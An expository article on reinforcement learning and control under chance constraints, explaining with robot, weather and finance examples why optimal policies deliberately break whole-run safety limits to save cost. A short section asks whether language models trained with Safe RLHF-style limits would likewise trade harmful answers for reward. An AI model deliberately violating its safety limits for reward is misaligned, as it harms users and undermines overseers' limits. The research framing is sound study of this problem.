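# Reinforcement learning under safety limits, and why optimal policies may choose unsafe actions

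## Safety limits on whole runs and the terms used to state them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, guided by a numerical score. Optimal control is an older engineering field that addresses much the same problem, usually starting with a model of the system. Tasks in both fields often require keeping some quantity low, such as fuel use or travel time, while keeping the system out of certain states, such as a collision. Most real systems are noisy, so designers can't guarantee that the system will avoid those states, and they limit the probability of entering them instead. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that NASA's ground operators took this approach with the Mars Exploration Rovers. Before atmospheric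 entry, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold (91% for Spirit, 96% for Opportunity) to decide whether to correct the trajectory.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the exact solution to a task of this form can include actions that will probably break the safety limit, simply because the safe alternatives do worse on the task's objective. To see how this can happen, we need to be fairly careful about what the limit restricts and what it allows.

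### A delivery robot

A robot might have to cross a cluttered floor and reach a drop-off point without hitting anything, while using as little battery as possible. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot of this kind in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, and most of the terms in this section come from their set-up.

The state is the information about the present needed to predict what comes next. For this robot, it is a position on a square floor, given by two coordinates between 0 and 10. An action is what the controller can do at one time step, which here means picking a speed between 0 and 3 and a heading. Random disturbances then push the robot a little off course, so the same action from the same spot can lead to different places. A run, which many papers call a trajectory or an episode, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In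 the simulation, it lasts at most 15 steps.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the controller has observed so far. Unlike a route planned in advance, it also gives an action for positions the robot was never meant to reach, for example if a disturbance pushes it towards a wall. A policy may also choose randomly among several actions, with fixed probabilities.

Operating cost is the quantity that the designer wants to keep low. In the simulation, it is the sum of the speeds over the run, which stands in for battery use. The word "cost" has other meanings in this literature. For example, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses "safety cost" for the harm that a policy should avoid. Operating cost never refers to such harm. An event that makes a run unsafe, such as driving into an obstacle, is called a violation.

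Schmid and colleagues count a delivery robot's run as unsafe if the robot hits an obstacle or has not reached the target by the last step. A robot that stays at its starting point therefore has an unsafe run with a very low cost.

### Writing the problem down

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every pair of state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. If each step also has an operating cost, one can look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

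A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on a second expected total. Write x₀, x₁, and so on for the states and u₀, u₁, and so on for the actions. If ℓ is the operating cost of a step and g is some other quantity that the designer cares about, the problem is to

minimise E[ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + …]

subject to E[g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + …] ≥ α.

The limit can equally well run the other way, as a ceiling on an expected total of something bad.

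The problem at the centre of the control papers is slightly different. For the 15-step robot it reads:

minimise E[ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x₁₄, u₁₄)]

subject to P(x₀, x₁, …, x₁₅ are all safe) ≥ α.

The second line is a joint chance constraint, called "joint" because a single probability covers all the steps together. The safety level α is the minimum probability of a safe run that the designer requires. In several of the robot simulations α is 0.6, so up to four runs in ten may be unsafe.

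The expectation in the first line averages over all runs, safe or unsafe, so a robot that crashes at step 3 and uses no battery afterwards lowers the average. The event "all states safe" is not a sum over steps, so the problem as written is not a constrained Markov decision process. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues turn it into one by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation, so its expected value at the end is exactly the probability of a safe run.

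Chance constraints date from the late 1950s, when Charnes and Cooper developed decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). The standard treatment of the constrained Markov decision process is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name.

### Four kinds of limit

"Keep the robot safe" can turn into at least four different mathematical demands:

- Per-step: at each time step, the probability of an unsafe state stays below some small number.
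- Whole-run: the probability that anything unsafe happens during the run stays below 1 − α. This is the joint chance constraint again.
- Expected violation: the average amount of violation per run, for instance the average number of unsafe steps, stays below a threshold.
- No violation at all: the run is safe with probability one.

Suppose a run has 20 steps and the risk at each step is 1%. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting through all 20 safely is 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, so the whole-run risk is about 18%. To limit the whole-run risk to 1%, a designer would have to reduce the risk at each step to roughly 0.05%.

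Unsafe steps may not be independent, however. If all the danger comes from one sensor that is either broken from the start or fine throughout, the unsafe steps are concentrated in a few runs. At the other extreme, no run contains more than one unsafe step.

| How the unsafe steps fall | Risk at each step | Average unsafe steps per run | Runs with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 1% | 0.2 | 1% |
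| Independently of each other | 1% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
| Never two in one run | 1% | 0.2 | 20% |

A per-step limit of 1% and an expected-violation limit of 0.2 both accept all three rows. Only the whole-run limit can tell them apart.

People use per-step limits mostly because some systems have no natural end. If each step carries an independent 1% risk, the probability of a clean record after 500 steps is already below 1%. Over an infinite run, Schmid and colleagues note, that probability is zero under mild assumptions. A whole-run limit would then be impossible to meet. For tasks that do end, they argue that a guarantee on the entire run is generally more meaningful. That seems right for a delivery, since it makes no difference to the customer at which step the robot crashed.

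Wachi and colleagues list seven kinds of safety limit and describe the limit on expected cumulative violations as one of the most popular. It is popular because it has the same additive form as the main objective, so the same algorithms can handle both. Limits on the probability of a violation over the whole run are hard to handle directly, and most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions.

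The usual approximation rests on Boole's inequality, which holds that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(any step unsafe) ≤ P(step 1 unsafe) + P(step 2 unsafe) + … = E[number of unsafe steps].

If the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.2, then at most 20% of runs can contain a violation. Ono and colleagues use this to replace a whole-run limit with an expected-violation limit of the same size. The replacement is conservative, and they argue that it overestimates the risk only slightly when the permitted risk is small and failures at different steps are independent. The table's middle row is consistent with this, with a bound of 20% and a true risk of 18.2%. In the top row, the bound is much too high, at 20% for a true risk of 1%.

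The inequality doesn't work in reverse. A robot that drives onto a forbidden strip in 5% of runs and stays there for ten steps each time averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so it meets a whole-run limit of 10% but fails an expected-violation limit of 0.2. Once the threshold reaches one unsafe step per run, an expected-violation limit guarantees nothing about whole runs, because a policy could meet it with one violation in every run. Which limit is stricter therefore depends on the threshold, and this is probably the best way to reconcile two descriptions that look contradictory. Ono and colleagues describe the expected-violation limit as the stricter of the two, while *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents the cumulative limit as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres,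 Gabbita and colleagues, who train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, also stress that the two are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of the cumulative limit can imply the probabilistic one.

A limit on the average also allows damage to vary widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left any number of times before it goes right and stops. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under the rule "never more than 5 units of damage", the best policy goes left exactly five times in every run. Under the rule "5 units of damage on average", the best policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. This also gives a mean of 5 units, but it implies that one run in six does no damage and about 16% of runs do ten units or more.

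The first of those two rules is a limit that must hold with certainty. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general form, P(total violation ≤ B) = 1, where a budget B of zero allows no violation at all. Most people mean no violations when they ask for a safe robot, but no policy can guarantee that for the delivery robot. The simulated disturbances follow a normal distribution, which has no upper bound, so there is always a tiny probability of a shove large enough to push the robot into an obstacle. Chance constraints avoid this problem by permitting violations "up to specified probability limits", as Charnes and Cooper put it in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963).

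This permission has no conditions. The limit restricts how often runs fail, and a failure from bad luck counts the same as one the policy causes on purpose to save battery, which is called deliberate violation.

### A price on lost safety

One can turn a limit into a price. Instead of demanding a probability of at least α, give the controller a credit for safety and let it minimise

E[operating cost] − λ × P(safe run).

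The multiplier λ (lambda) is the amount of operating cost that counts as equal to a drop of 1 in the probability of a safe run. At λ = 20, a policy that lowers this probability by one percentage point must save at least 0.2 units of battery to offset the loss.

Suppose the robot can take a detour that costs 17 units on average and succeeds 95% of the time, or a shortcut that costs 12 and succeeds 70% of the time. The shortcut saves 5 units but lowers the probability of success by 0.25, which adds a penalty of 0.25λ. The penalty is 3.5 units at λ = 14, so the shortcut has the lower total cost, and 7.5 units at λ = 30, so the detour does. The totals are equal at λ = 20.

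Schmid and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the shortcut was a narrow slit through an obstacle. At λ = 14 the robot went through the slit and 46% of runs succeeded, with an average operating cost of 12.41 for the successful ones. At λ = 20 it went around the obstacle, 96% of runs succeeded, and the average rose to 16.99. The success rate rose unevenly, by one percentage point between λ = 14 and 16 and by 32 points between 18 and 20. These figures come from safe-optimal control, their variant of the problem, which removes the operating cost of unsafe runs from the objective. The 2023 paper proves that in the standard problem, too, a higher λ never makes the best policy less safe.

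The designer sets α, and an algorithm searches for the λ at which the best policy just meets it, so nobody has to choose the penalty for a crash in advance. Ono and colleagues see this as an advantage over the older practice of assigning an arbitrary penalty to failure, since the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure. The method still penalizes failure, but the size of the penalty depends on α and on how much reward must be given up for safety in the task, and the designer may never look at it.

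The kind of limit determines how often the robot can lose λ in a run. With a whole-run limit, it loses this credit once, at the first violation, and later violations in that run carry no further penalty. With a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, it loses λ at every unsafe step.

### What "risk-seeking" means

A policy that breaks the limit to save operating cost is "risk-seeking" only in the narrow sense that it accepts a violation in exchange for a saving. In economics the word usually describes someone who prefers a gamble to a sure amount with the same average. The optimal policy is neutral towards variation in operating cost, because only the expected operating cost enters the problem. If one route always uses 10 units of battery and an equally safe route uses 5 or 15 with equal probability, the two routes rank equally. The policy trades safety for savings at the fixed rate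 λ. Schmid and colleagues describe this as a concern with averages over infinitely many trials from the same starting state.

### The question about language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with the aim of maximising one quantity while limiting another. Wachi and colleagues give the example of Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback designed to balance helpfulness against harm. The helpfulness that the model loses by staying within the limit corresponds to the robot's battery use, and a harmful answer corresponds to a collision.

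It is much less clear whether language models and agents behave the same way. The result about robots concerns exact optima, which an engineer can compute for a small floor plan but nobody can compute for a language model. Training might stop well short of the optimum, or the limit might take a form that rewards violations less, or more. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models and agents trained under safety limits break those limits more often when the safe option means giving up more reward.

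## Why an optimal policy can choose to break a safety limit

When a safety limit applies to a whole run, a robot may drive into a forbidden area because the optimal policy chooses to, although an engineer would usually suspect a bug or a poor model of the floor. The reason can be seen in the calculation that produces the policy, which works backwards from the end of the run.

### Remembering whether the run is still safe

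Dynamic programming is the standard way to find an optimal policy. It starts at the last step and works out the lowest achievable operating cost from every state. Then it moves back one step, uses those results to compare the available actions, and repeats this until it reaches the start. The method only works if the state includes everything that matters for the future. Under a joint chance constraint, a robot's position on the floor is not enough, because a robot that has already hit an obstacle can no longer have a safe run, while a robot at the same spot that hasn't hit anything still can.

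The memory bit b, which Schmid and colleagues added in 2023, supplies the missing information: it is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Ávila and Junca had already enlarged the state in *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) for a related problem, in which a controller tries to reach one set of states while keeping the probability of ever entering another set below a threshold. They pointed out that the process continues after it enters the bad set but evolves differently from then on, which suggests that the current position alone can't be enough.

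With the bit in place, the backward calculation takes two lines. Write Jₖ(x, b) for the lowest achievable value, from step k onwards, of the expected operating cost minus λ times the probability of a safe run. If n is the last step, then

Jₙ(x, b) = ℓₙ(x) − λb

Jₖ(x, b) = minimum over actions u of { ℓₖ(x, u) + E[Jₖ₊₁(x′, b′)] }

where x′ and b′ are the next state and the next value of the bit, and ℓₙ(x) is any operating cost attached to the final state (zero for the delivery robot). The credit λ appears only in the first line. The robot collects it once, at the end, if b is still 1.

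Now suppose b is 0. It will stay 0, so the credit can no longer be earned and λ drops out of both lines. The remaining problem is to minimise operating cost with no safety limit. This problem is the same for every value of λ, so the algorithm only has to solve it once. If a robot's only operating cost comes from movement, it minimises this cost after a violation by standing still, even in the middle of the forbidden area.

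### When the riskier action wins

While b is still 1, each available action u leads to some expected operating cost C(u) over the rest of the run and some probability V(u) of finishing safely, assuming that the robot acts optimally afterwards. The recursion picks the action with the lowest C(u) − λV(u). Take a safer action s and a riskier action r. The riskier one wins when

C(s) − C(r) > λ × [V(s) − V(r)].

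The robot now repeats the earlier comparison between a detour and a shortcut at every step, using what it has observed so far.

The rule sets no minimum for V(r). An action that is certain to break the limit has V(r) = 0, and the optimal policy still chooses it whenever doing so saves more than λV(s). This threshold falls as the safe alternative gets worse, so it can be very low for a robot in trouble.

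One can make this exact by asking what a robot with a clean record would lose if its bit dropped to 0 on the spot. The loss is Jₖ(x, 0) − Jₖ(x, 1), which works out as

λ × (probability of still finishing safely) − (extra operating cost of trying to).

The extra operating cost is the difference from the policy with the lowest operating cost from the same state. Suppose λ is 20 and staying safe adds 5 units of operating cost. A robot with a 95% chance of finishing safely would lose 20 × 0.95 − 5 = 14 units by violating the limit. If a gust pushed it off course and its chance fell to 30%, it would lose only 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 unit, so any violation that saved it more than one unit would be worthwhile. The loss can't go below zero, because a robot with a clean record can always follow the policy with the lowest operating cost and keep whatever chance of the credit that policy gives it. But the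 loss can reach zero, and then the robot has no reason to avoid a violation.

Under this rule, a robot first stops trying to stay safe in states where safety has become unlikely or would require giving up a lot of reward. These are probably the states where a human supervisor would most want it to keep trying.

### An illustration with two kinds of weather

In this invented example, a vehicle makes one trip a day. The weather is clear with probability 0.9 and stormy with probability 0.1, and the controller observes the weather before choosing an action. The safe action always succeeds and costs 2 units in clear weather and 20 in a storm. The unsafe action always fails and costs 1 unit in either weather.

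A vehicle that always acts safely has an expected operating cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. If the designer sets α at 0.90, the vehicle is allowed to fail on one trip in ten. A failure saves 1 unit on a clear day and 19 in a storm, so the optimal policy acts safely on every clear day and fails in every storm. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, half that of always acting safely.

At α = 0.95, the limit allows only half as many failures. The optimal policy now fails in half of the storms, for example by tossing a coin each time, and its expected cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.85.

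| Safety level α | Clear days that fail | Storms that fail | Expected operating cost | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 9 | all | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.90 | none | all | 1.90 | anything from 1 to 19 |
| 0.95 | none | half | 2.85 | 19 |
| 1.00 | none | none | 3.80 | 19 or more |

The values of λ follow from the rule. In a storm the vehicle compares 20 − λ with 1, so it fails if λ is below 19, acts safely if λ is above 19, and is indifferent at exactly 19. At α = 0.95 it has to be indifferent, so λ = 19, because otherwise it would fail in all storms or in none. On a clear day it compares 2 − λ with 1, so it switches at λ = 1. λ is also the rate at which the expected cost rises with α, so between 0.90 and 1.00 each extra percentage point of safety raises the expected cost by 0.19 units.

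Most of the saving comes from choosing which trips fail. If the vehicle ignored the weather and failed on a random tenth of its trips, it would meet the same limit of 0.90, but its expected operating cost would be 3.52, a saving of 0.28 over perfect safety. Failing only in storms saves 1.9.

During a storm, the vehicle has no chance of a safe trip, even though the designer asked for 90% safety and an action that is certain to succeed is available. The 90% figure is still correct because it is an average over all weather, and all the safe trips happen on clear days.

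### Tossing a coin between failing and trying

In 2026, Schmid and colleagues gave an even smaller example, with a single step and no weather. The controller can either do nothing, which has zero cost and always fails, or make an attempt that has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required safety level is 0.25.

If the controller makes the attempt with probability p, the expected operating cost is p and the probability of success is p/2. The limit requires p/2 ≥ 0.25, so p must be at least 0.5, and the expected cost is lowest at exactly 0.5. A controller that always makes the attempt also meets the limit, with a success rate of 50%, twice the required minimum, but its operating cost is 1 unit instead of 0.5. A controller that never makes the attempt breaks the limit.

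Under the optimal policy, three runs in four fail. In a third of these failures the controller tries and is unlucky, and in the rest it never tries. A successful run has a cost of 1 unit under either policy, so the coin toss reduces cost only through the runs that the controller abandons at the outset.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the same behaviour in systems where the controller can't observe the state directly, and calls it "stochastic self-destruction". The limit there applies to an expected total, so the optimal policy randomises between plans that exceed the limit and earn more reward and plans that respect it and earn less, keeping the average within the limit.

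According to the paper, banning randomness is not a cure, because policies that never randomise can show the same behaviour. In the weather example at α = 0.90, the optimal policy uses no randomness and fails in every storm. A ban does help at α = 0.95, where the only policy without randomness that meets the limit is the one that always acts safely, so the vehicle would have to incur the full 3.8. In the one-step example, a ban would likewise force the controller to try every time. But the ban helps in these two cases only because there are so few options. With many kinds of weather, each rare, a policy could get close to any α without randomness by failing in some kinds and not in others.

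### When the trade-off disappears

Before solving anything, Schmid and colleagues check for two border cases.

One is that the policy with the lowest operating cost is already safe enough. The limit then doesn't bind, and λ is zero. Deliberate violations can still occur, though. If the safe action in the weather example cost 0.5 on clear days instead of 2, the lowest-cost policy would act safely on clear days and fail in every storm. It would meet a limit of 0.90 even with λ at zero. Deliberate violations disappear only if safety is the lowest-cost option in every state the vehicle may reach where failure is a choice.

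In the other border case, α equals the highest probability of safety that any policy can attain. The policy then can't accept a lower probability of safety to reduce operating cost. This happens at α = 1 in the weather example and at α = 0.5 in the one-step example, where the controller has to try every time. If α is higher still, no policy meets the limit. Even when the limit can be met, the robot may fail by chance, and after a failure it still minimises operating cost alone.

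A designer who uses a penalty instead of a limit can get close to this case by raising the penalty λ. Schmid and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the highest attainable safety by at most the difference in operating cost between the safest policy and the chosen one, divided by λ. If that difference is 20 units, λ = 2,000 guarantees a policy within one percentage point of the maximum.

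The trade-off also disappears if the operating cost includes the full cost of failure. Suppose each failed trip in the weather example adds a repair bill F. Failing in a storm then saves 19 − F, so once F exceeds 19, the safe action is cheaper in every kind of weather and the designer hardly needs a limit.

A repair bill smaller than that has no effect on the policy, which is perhaps surprising. At α = 0.95 with F = 10, the vehicle still fails in half of the storms. To see why, write the priced objective with the bill included:

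C − λV + F × (1 − V) = C − (λ + F) × V + F.

The last term is a constant, so the best policy depends only on the sum λ + F. The limit fixes that sum at 19. If the designer adds a failure penalty of F = 10, λ falls from 19 to 9 and the best policy stays the same. A failure penalty therefore has no effect until it exceeds the value λ had without it. Designers who respond to deliberate violations with a moderate penalty, while keeping the limit in place, should expect to see the same violations again.

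This argument covers a penalty that applies once per failed run. A penalty for every unsafe step does change the policy, because leaving the unsafe area quickly or entering it late reduces the total penalty. Schmid and colleagues don't consider this a fix either, because it no longer solves the original problem exactly and doesn't necessarily produce meaningful behaviour.

### Is the policy just answering the question?

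A natural defence of the optimal policy is that it does what the designer asked, which was to keep at least 90% of runs safe at the lowest expected operating cost. On this view, if the designer also cared about which runs fail, or why, they should have included that in the problem.

This diagnosis seems right. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* also attributes the behaviour to how the problem is posed, not to the algorithms that solve it. A better algorithm therefore would not fix this, and one that gets closer to the optimum could well produce more deliberate violations than a worse one.

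According to Schmid and colleagues, that question suits applications in which the system returns to its initial state after each run, the runs repeat infinitely often, and the constraint becomes redundant once it is broken.

A parcel service that promises to deliver 95% of its parcels on time is a fairly close example. It makes thousands of deliveries, and each van starts from the depot again the next morning. If the promise doesn't limit how late a parcel can be, then once a parcel is late, the driver may as well take the cheapest route.

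Averaging over infinitely many attempts is a bad fit for a Mars landing, because the spacecraft lands only once and its operators will never experience that average. Tossing a coin to choose between a costly landing and a deliberate crash would be absurd, no matter how good the average result was.

Passenger flights repeat often enough, but a crash is not followed by a reset. In 2026, Schmid and colleagues illustrated a catastrophic, irreversible violation with an airline that minimises fuel use. They argue that the fuel a crashed aircraft didn't burn is irrelevant and should not count towards the airline's operating profit, but the standard problem counts it as a saving.

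Their example of a reversible violation is a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the nominal 23 °C. They write that this is no great concern and that the temperature can return to its normal range afterwards. Trading some comfort for lower bills seems reasonable here, but the example doesn't fully meet the conditions from 2023, because a comfort limit is not redundant once it is broken. Suppose each day is one run, and the rooms get too warm at ten in the morning. Under a whole-run limit, the controller would have no reason to cool them again before midnight, although the people inside would still want it to. A limit on the expected number of warm hours would suit the building better. People often want a reversible violation to be reversed, so a limit may not be redundant after such a violation.

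Even where all the conditions hold, the defence depends on λ reflecting the harm a failure does. At α = 0.95 the vehicle fails in half of the storms because this saves 19 units each time. If a failed trip does 10 units of harm beyond its operating cost, these failures are sensible, and the designer could have allowed more of them. If it does 500 units of harm, the designer made a mistake in setting α at 0.95, since a safe trip would have had an operating cost of 20 units. The policy looks the same in both cases, but the designer can catch the mistake by comparing λ at the end of the calculation with the known harm of a failure. This check is less informative at α = 0.90, where any λ from 1 to 19 fits.

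The average can also hide which customers bear the failures. If we replace the storms with a hilly district where 10% of the customers live, the arithmetic stays the same, and at α = 0.90 the optimal policy never delivers to the hills. Schmid and colleagues' conditions exclude this case in a way, since every run is supposed to start from the same initial state. But a designer who pools different customers into one success rate may not notice that this condition fails.

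### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Failing in every storm is part of the best plan for α = 0.90 when the plan is made before the weather is known. Someone who started planning after a storm had arrived, with the same 90% safety requirement, would instead act safely nine times out of ten and pay 18.1 units on average.

In ordinary sequential decision problems, an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming depends on it. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that limits on expected quantities can make this principle fail, even when the optimal policy is unique.

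Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example and reply to it. A system starts in state x. It has a 50% chance of falling into a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, regardless of what the controller does. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the controller chooses between two actions. One earns $10 per step, and the other earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

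A plan made at x can't include the $20 action at y, because the overall share would be half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%, which is above the 12.5% limit. A plan made at y can include it, because the share counted from y is only 10%. So the best plan made at x chooses the $10 action at y, while the best plan made at y chooses the $20 action.

Chong and colleagues answer that the plan from x is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The region that the system didn't enter has already used up part of the allowance, which leaves a limit of 5% at y. Only the $10 action meets that limit.

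The same calculation applies to the weather example. Clear days contribute 0.9 to the probability of a safe trip, so the probability of safety required in a storm is (α − 0.9)/0.1. This is 0 at α = 0.90 and 0.5 at α = 0.95, and the optimal policy acts safely in a storm with that probability. Unlike in Haviv's example, where trouble in one branch makes the limit stricter in the other, success on clear days relaxes the limit in storms. At α = 0.90 it removes the limit in storms entirely.

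The relaxation can become extreme when the branch is rare. Chong and colleagues give the example of a lottery player who wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the player loses, which is nearly certain, buying a yacht would raise the share to 0.4, so the limit rules it out. If the player wins, the optimal plan is to squander everything, as long as the chance of winning is below 1 in 11. This is because winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards hardly affects the average, not because the winner is wealthy. By their formula, a 1% chance of winning gives the winner an allowance of 10.2, on a scale where 1 means being broke all the time.

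The paper also proves that the multiplier λ, unlike the limit α, stays the same in every state that the optimal policy reaches. If a controller recomputes its plan during a run, it will therefore keep its original plan, even in storms, as long as λ is fixed. If α is fixed instead, the plan will change. In the weather example, the controller would then act safely in nine storms out of ten but start failing on a tenth of the clear days, for an overall cost of 3.52.

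However, replanning with the same α can break the original safety limit. Suppose a plan takes a 10% risk at the first step and none afterwards, which just meets α = 0.90. If the robot survives that step and replans with a new 90% requirement for the rest of the run, it may take another 10% risk. Its overall chance of surviving both risks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Other work restores consistency by enlarging the state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that a chance constraint or an expectation constraint at the final step breaks consistency when the plan depends only on the usual state, and that a larger state restores it. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes the plan depend on the current level of the constraint as well as the state. In the weather example, the vehicle's state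 on entering the storm would include its remaining level, 0.5 or 0, and the vehicle would plan from that. This makes the plan consistent from start to finish but doesn't change it, so a vehicle whose remaining level is 0 still fails in every storm.

Chong and colleagues see the complaint behind Haviv's example as one about time consistency. Following Shapiro, they define this as the requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. When a vehicle is already in a storm, a clear day is no longer possible, yet the policy lets the vehicle fail because clear days go well. Haviv prefers sample-path constraints, which every realisation of the process must satisfy with probability one. These satisfy Bellman's principle and would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money, but they can be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, no policy meets the limit,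 because half of all realisations end up in the region where bad states take up 20% of the time. For a single delivery, a sample-path limit would amount to setting α = 1, which is impossible when random disturbances have no upper bound.

Chong and colleagues therefore suggest applying limits only to what a decision can affect. At y the controller cannot influence whether the system enters the 20% region, so that region should not count against it. Likewise, no one controls the weather, so the vehicle should have one limit for storms and another for clear days. With α = 0.90 for each, it acts safely in nine storms out of ten, which is much closer to what most designers would have intended. But it still chooses to fail in one storm in ten, and on one clear day in ten, when failing saves only one unit.

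## Loss limits in finance and objections from decision theory

Banks and investment funds also work under limits on how often large losses may happen, but not on how large those losses may be. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a given small probability over a given period. If a bank's monthly value-at-risk at 1% is $10 million, it has a 1% chance of losing more than that in a month, but managers can't tell from the figure whether it would lose $11 million or $500 million. The measure had become the industry standard by the late 1990s, and from January 1998 regulators let large banks use it to set the capital they hold against market losses.

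A manager who keeps value-at-risk below a cap faces a chance constraint, which requires final wealth W to stay above a floor with probability at least α. If wealth may fall below the floor with probability at most 1%, then α = 0.99.

### An investor who leaves the worst markets uninsured

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out what the best investment plan looks like under such a cap. Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth on a fixed date. Utility u(W) rises with wealth but flattens out, so an extra dollar matters more to the investor when poor. Markets are complete, which means that the investor can buy any pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the market, as long as the total price fits the starting budget. The problem is to

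maximise E[u(W)]

subject to E[ξW] ≤ starting wealth and P(W ≥ floor) ≥ α.

Here ξ is today's price of one dollar delivered in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. ξ is high in states where share prices have collapsed, because wealth is scarce.

Without the second limit, the investor buys wealth in each state until its marginal utility u′(W) equals yξ, where y is a multiplier for the budget. With the limit, the states fall into three groups:

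- In good states (low ξ), the investor follows the same rule and ends above the floor.
- In middle states, the investor ends exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states (high ξ), the investor follows the same rule again and ends far below the floor.

This is the price rule from the control problem, with λ measured in utility. The investor earns a credit λ in every state where wealth reaches the floor. Raising wealth to the floor sacrifices more utility as ξ rises, because each dollar costs more and the gap is larger. The investor therefore insures the middle states and stops where the sacrifice exceeds λ. The uninsured states are the worst ones, with a total probability of exactly 1 − α, and cautious and bold investors leave the same states uninsured.

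Basak and Shapiro's plots use logarithmic utility, a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a one-year horizon and a permitted loss probability of 1%. With these values, their formulas give the following results, which include an investor who insures every state for comparison.

| Investor | Chance of ending below 0.9 | Wealth in good states | Wealth where the worst 1% of states begins |
|---|---|---|---|
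| No limit | 28% | highest | 0.45 |
| Value-at-risk limit | 1% | 11% lower | 0.40 |
| Full insurance | 0% | 13% lower | 0.90 |

At ξ = 1.5, a middle state, topping up to the floor reduces the investor's objective by 0.10 units of utility. At ξ = 2.23, where the worst 1% begins, it would reduce the objective by 0.44, which equals λ. The investor ends with 0.90 just below that boundary and 0.40 just above it, and no state gives an amount in between.

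The table also shows the paper's best-known result, which is that when a large loss comes, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. The investor pays to insure the middle states with money taken from every other state, including the worst ones. Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected loss in the worst states is at least as large as without the limit, assuming a standard family of utility functions and a constant interest rate and market price of risk. Across the combinations of risk aversion, horizon and loss probability that they tabulate, the limit makes losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger.

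The plan also leads to odd trading before the final date. When the market has fallen close to the boundary between the middle and worst states, the investor puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an investor without a limit would. A recovery would bring wealth back up to the floor, and if the market falls further, the plan already accepts ending below the floor in those states. Once the market is so low that the floor is almost certainly out of reach, the investor goes back to trading as if there were no limit.

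### Limiting the size of the loss

Basak and Shapiro argue that these problems arise because the limit ignores the size of a loss. They propose limiting the expected shortfall below the floor instead, with each state's shortfall weighted by its price ξ. Under the probability limit, raising wealth from 0.40 to 0.60 in a bad state does not help meet the limit, because 0.60 is still below the floor of 0.90. Under the new limit, every dollar of shortfall avoided helps. The investor still accepts losses in the worst states but partly insures against them. Compared with an investor who has no limit, this investor ends up with more wealth in those states and never puts a larger share of wealth in stocks.

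They report that in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times larger under the value-at-risk limit than under the expected-loss limit. The ratio depends a lot on how tight the expected-loss limit is. In some of their cases for an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, they set that limit so that total losses have roughly the same present value under both limits, and the ratio is between 1.3 and 2. The investor with the value-at-risk limit suffers the whole shortfall in the worst states, while the investor with the expected-loss limit spreads it over more states.

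Expected-violation limits in reinforcement learning usually have no price weights. Basak and Shapiro also solve the problem with an unweighted limit, where wealth in the worst states satisfies u′(W) = z₁ξ − z₂. Here z₁ is the multiplier on the budget and z₂ is the multiplier on expected shortfall. Because z₁ must be higher than it is for an investor with no limit, an investor under the unweighted limit also ends up poorer than one with no limit when ξ is high enough. With the price distribution in their examples, ξ would be that high extremely rarely, so the repair mostly works without the weights too.

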